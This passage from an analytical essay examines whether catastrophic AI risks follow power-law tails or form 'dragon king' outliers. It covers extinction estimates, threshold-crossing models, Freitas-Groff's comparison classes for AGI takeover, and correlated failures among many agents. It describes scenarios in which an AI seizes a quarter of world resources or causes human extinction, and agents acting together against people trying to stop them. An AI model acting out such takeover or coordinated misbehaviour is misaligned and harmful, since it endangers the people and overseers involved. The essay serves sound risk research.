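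### Where the tail bends

Grilo objects that extrapolating a power law ignores the fact that deaths can't exceed the number of people alive. Taken literally, a power law implies that a death toll of four billion is as likely to grow to eight billion as a toll of eight billion is to grow to 16 billion.

How the tail approaches the limit matters a lot. Grilo applied his power law to the ratio of the population at the start of a year to the population at the end. Losing 90% of people gives a ratio of 10, and losing 99% gives 100. He counts humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survive, which is a ratio of about two million for a population of ten billion.

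Suppose the exponent is 1 and a catastrophe has killed at least 10% of people. A power law in deaths and a power law in the ratio both give an 11% chance that it killed at least 90%. But the chance of extinction is one in ten under the power law in deaths and one in 1.8 million under the power law in the ratio. This is why Cotton-Barratt complained that using a ratio makes extinction almost impossible by assumption. No record includes a loss of more than 90% of humanity, so the data can't show which curve is right.

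Grilo also used forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about catastrophes from all causes before 2100. The superforecasters gave a 9.05% chance that more than 10% of people would die in a catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction. The experts gave 20% and 6%. The table compares the chance of extinction in each case, given that at least 10% of people die.

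| Basis | Chance of extinction, given a loss of at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Dickens, AI within ten years | 98% |
| Tournament experts, all causes | 30% |
| Power law in deaths, b = 0.60 | 25% |
| Tournament superforecasters, all causes | 11% |
| Power law in the population ratio, exponent 1 | 0.00005% |

The experts' forecasts are close to the power law for wars, while the superforecasters expected probability to fall more steeply with size. Unlike Dickens's figures, neither group's figures suggest that catastrophes skip the middle sizes. But the tournament figures combine all causes, so more ordinary risks from war and disease could hide an all-or-nothing risk from AI.

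A limit on size doesn't necessarily make the largest events rare. In the experiment with two circuits, the limit on how far the circuits could diverge caused the largest events to pile up just below it. Human extinction could act as a similar limit if every sufficiently powerful AI catastrophe killed everyone.

AI could also more easily be an exception if the tail bends down. Grilo guessed that the chance of extinction between 2023 and 2100 was about 0.1%, nearly all of it from advanced AI. That is much lower than the 1.3% chance of a war with eight billion deaths over the same period, which Clauset's line implies if extended without a bend. But Grilo thinks the tail bends sharply, and he estimates the chance of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion per year. His AI risk, spread evenly over the 77 years, is 13 in a million per year, about two million times as high. On his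 figures, extinction from AI would therefore lie far above the tail of at least one familiar kind of catastrophe.

The third step of the argument is trivially true if AI adds any risk at all to the existing total. How much it adds matters more. The first two premises describe the mechanism and the sizes it produces, but not how often it occurs, which corresponds to w in the mixture calculation. Someone could accept both premises and still put the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. Dickens's 6% within ten years is about 35 times what the unbent war line implies, but it comes from his 30% and 20% figures, which he described as off-the-cuff.

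### A model of crossing a threshold

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive the sizes of AI catastrophes from a model of sudden change. The model describes an AI system by a single number x, which might measure how far its behaviour departs from what people want. A control parameter θ varies at random. When θ is below a critical value θ_c, the system stays near x = 0 and causes no loss. When θ exceeds θ_c, the system moves to a different state, and the loss Y grows with x, for example as x^p.

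Perrier concludes that the losses have a tail close to a power law, and that limiting the chance of crossing the threshold is effectively the same as limiting the chance of an extreme loss. But the paper mixes two cases that behave in opposite ways. Here u is the distance past the threshold, θ − θ_c, and m is a positive number.

In the first case, x is largest just past the threshold and falls as u to the power of −m. A loss above y then requires the parameter to land within a small distance of the threshold. If f is the probability density of θ just above θ_c, then for large y

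$$P(Y > y) \approx f\,y^{-1/(mp)}$$

This is a power law with b = 1/(mp), even if θ varies very little. If m is 1/2 and p is 2, b is 1, so a loss 100 times larger requires landing 100 times closer to the threshold. The two circuits' power law arose similarly, from how close they came to an unstable point. Perrier reverses the condition, requiring a landing at least that far past the threshold. Since that distance shrinks to zero for large losses, almost every crossing would then cause an unlimited loss.

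In the second case, x starts near zero and grows as u to the power of m. Large losses now require the parameter to go far past the threshold:

$$P(Y > y) = P\left(u > y^{1/(mp)}\right)$$

The distance grows with the size of the loss, so the tail depends on the distribution of θ. If θ has a power-law tail with exponent k, the losses have one with exponent b = k/(mp). If θ follows a bell curve and mp is 1, the losses have a thin tail, so the threshold doesn't create a heavy tail by itself.

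Perrier's worked example belongs to the second case. It uses the potential

$$V(x) = x^3 - \theta x$$

A system settles at the minimum of the potential, here x = √(θ/3). This minimum exists only when θ is positive, and it moves away from zero smoothly as θ increases. A system that has just crossed the threshold therefore hardly changes, although the text describes a sudden jump.

The model would produce dragon kings if x jumped to a large value at the threshold and then changed little. Every crossing would cause a loss of about the same enormous size, with no losses between zero and that size.

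| State after crossing the threshold | Distribution of losses |
|---|---|
| Extremely large at first, smaller further past | Power law with b = 1/(mp) |
| Near zero at first, larger further past | Heavy tail only if the parameter has one |
| Jumps to a large, nearly constant value | Separate group of giant losses |

So a threshold is compatible with a power law, a thin tail or a separate group. The model can't support the second premise without evidence about which case applies to AI. Perrier suggests that θ might represent computing power, how autonomously a system acts, or the strength of attacks on its safeguards, but says the choice is still open. Since the simple model has no losses below the threshold, it also has no smaller AI incidents from which to extrapolate.

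Perrier recommends monitoring the parameter and keeping it well below the threshold, which would help in all three cases. But a small overshoot of the threshold would be most dangerous in the first case and nearly harmless in the second.

### An outlier of what?

Whether an event is an outlier depends on which events it is compared with. Suppose the deadliest AI accident on record has killed 100 people and the next one kills 10,000. If AI accidents follow a power law with b = 1, the chance that the deadliest kills at least 100 times as many people as the second deadliest is 1%, so the new accident would be a strong candidate for a dragon king. But its death toll would be ordinary among major wars and epidemics. About 83% of the wars in Clauset's fitted tail would be expected to kill more than 10,000 soldiers, and the median epidemic in Cirillo and Taleb's list killed 76,000 people.

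In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff shows how much forecasts depend on the choice of comparison. Freitas-Groff collects groups of events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across most tasks, and uses each group to estimate the chance of human extinction over 50 years. The table gives the weighted averages.

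| Comparison class | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Species affected by a newly dominant species | 6.7% |
| Previous threatening inventions | 3.9% |
| AI incidents so far | 0.07% |
| Other suggested causes of human extinction | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. The first class includes the large animals that died out soon after humans arrived and the island birds that disappeared after people introduced mammals. It fits the idea of AI as a more intelligent competitor, but an AI might not compete with humans the way one species competes with another. The estimate from inventions is above zero only because of the prior, since no invention has caused extinction.

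The estimate from AI incidents assumes that a curve fitted to the frequency of serious incidents can be extended to eight billion deaths. Freitas-Groff calls the result "tenuous and poor fit". Grilo also extrapolated to get his 0.004%, but from forecasts of small AI catastrophes. If the first premise is right, neither calculation can measure the risk, because the small catastrophes don't involve the mechanism that would cause extinction.

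Deaths may also be the wrong measure. Freitas-Groff's average estimates for the share of human resources that AGI would come to control are about 16% to 26%, much higher than the average estimates for extinction. If an AI took control of a quarter of the world's resources without killing anyone, that would be unprecedented, but a list of disasters ranked by deaths would leave it out.

The right comparison depends on what the forecaster wants to know. A government deciding how to divide spending between AI safety and pandemic preparation needs to compare AI disasters with other kinds. An engineer looking for the first sign of a new mechanism would learn more by comparing an incident with other AI incidents, because the new mechanism might produce a disaster that is still small compared with a war.

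### How severe AI incidents have been

As of 2026, the evidence on the severity of AI incidents consists mostly of examples. Trout and colleagues report that the worst cases appear to be getting worse. Their examples run from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025 and 2026. They attribute the trend to AI agents' capabilities improving faster than their reliability, and describe it as a sign of thickening tails.

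A rising maximum is weak evidence of a thicker tail, because the worst incident also tends to be larger when there are more incidents. In a power law, the typical size of the largest event grows with the number of events raised to the power 1/b. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If the number of incidents also quadrupled, the worst one would typically be about four times as severe for b = 1 and ten times as severe for b = 0.60, even if the tail stayed the same. The examples are also hard to place on one scale, since a wrong refund costs money, while a lawsuit over a death is an allegation that a court may reject.

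Insurance claims might eventually provide better data, but Trout and colleagues say that most AI risk currently falls under cyber and liability policies that don't price it separately. They want insurers to build a shared database of incidents and governments to require companies to disclose severe ones. Even then, a tail fitted to last year's incidents would describe much weaker systems, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete is doubling about every four months.

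The same work considers a future AI catastrophe that causes about $100 billion in direct damage and could lead to several trillion dollars in lost economic output if it caused a wider slowdown. The direct damage would be less than the $166 billion that Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimated for Fukushima.

AI agents can also fail together, which could turn many small failures into a large one. Kasirzadeh describes errors in one AI's output that grow as other systems build on them. Agents that run on the same model can also share its defects.

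Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If they act independently, about 12 misbehave on an average day, and more than 30 almost never do. If they all act alike, none misbehaves on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,200 do on the other day. The average is the same in both cases, but only the second case produces a separate group of very large events. In terms of Sornette's diagram, copies of the same AI model have low heterogeneity, and any messages they exchange couple them.

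But harm doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of agents. If 700 agents attack the same company, they may do little more damage than 70 would.

### Why a test would come too late

The statistical tests need a suspected dragon king in the data, so they could confirm an AI dragon king only after a catastrophe that left survivors to run them. Years without a catastrophe don't rule one out, because people can only observe a history in which they survived.

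A smaller AI disaster could give an earlier result. With 20 AI incidents above the threshold and b = 1, the DK-test would be significant if the worst incident were at least about 26 times as severe as the second worst. If the second worst had killed 50 people, a disaster with 1,300 deaths would be significant. But this would show only that the disaster lay above the tail of AI incidents. Its mechanism might have been unable to kill more people than that, in which case the disaster would be no evidence that AI could kill billions.

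Researchers can gather evidence about the mechanism before any disaster. In a setting where AI agents can do no harm, they can vary how capable a group of agents is and how freely the agents communicate, and see whether failures begin to split into small and very large ones. Osorio and colleagues did something similar with seizures in rats. A result like theirs for AI agents would support the second premise, but it would not show whether the same split occurs outside the laboratory, where agents face people who are trying to stop them.
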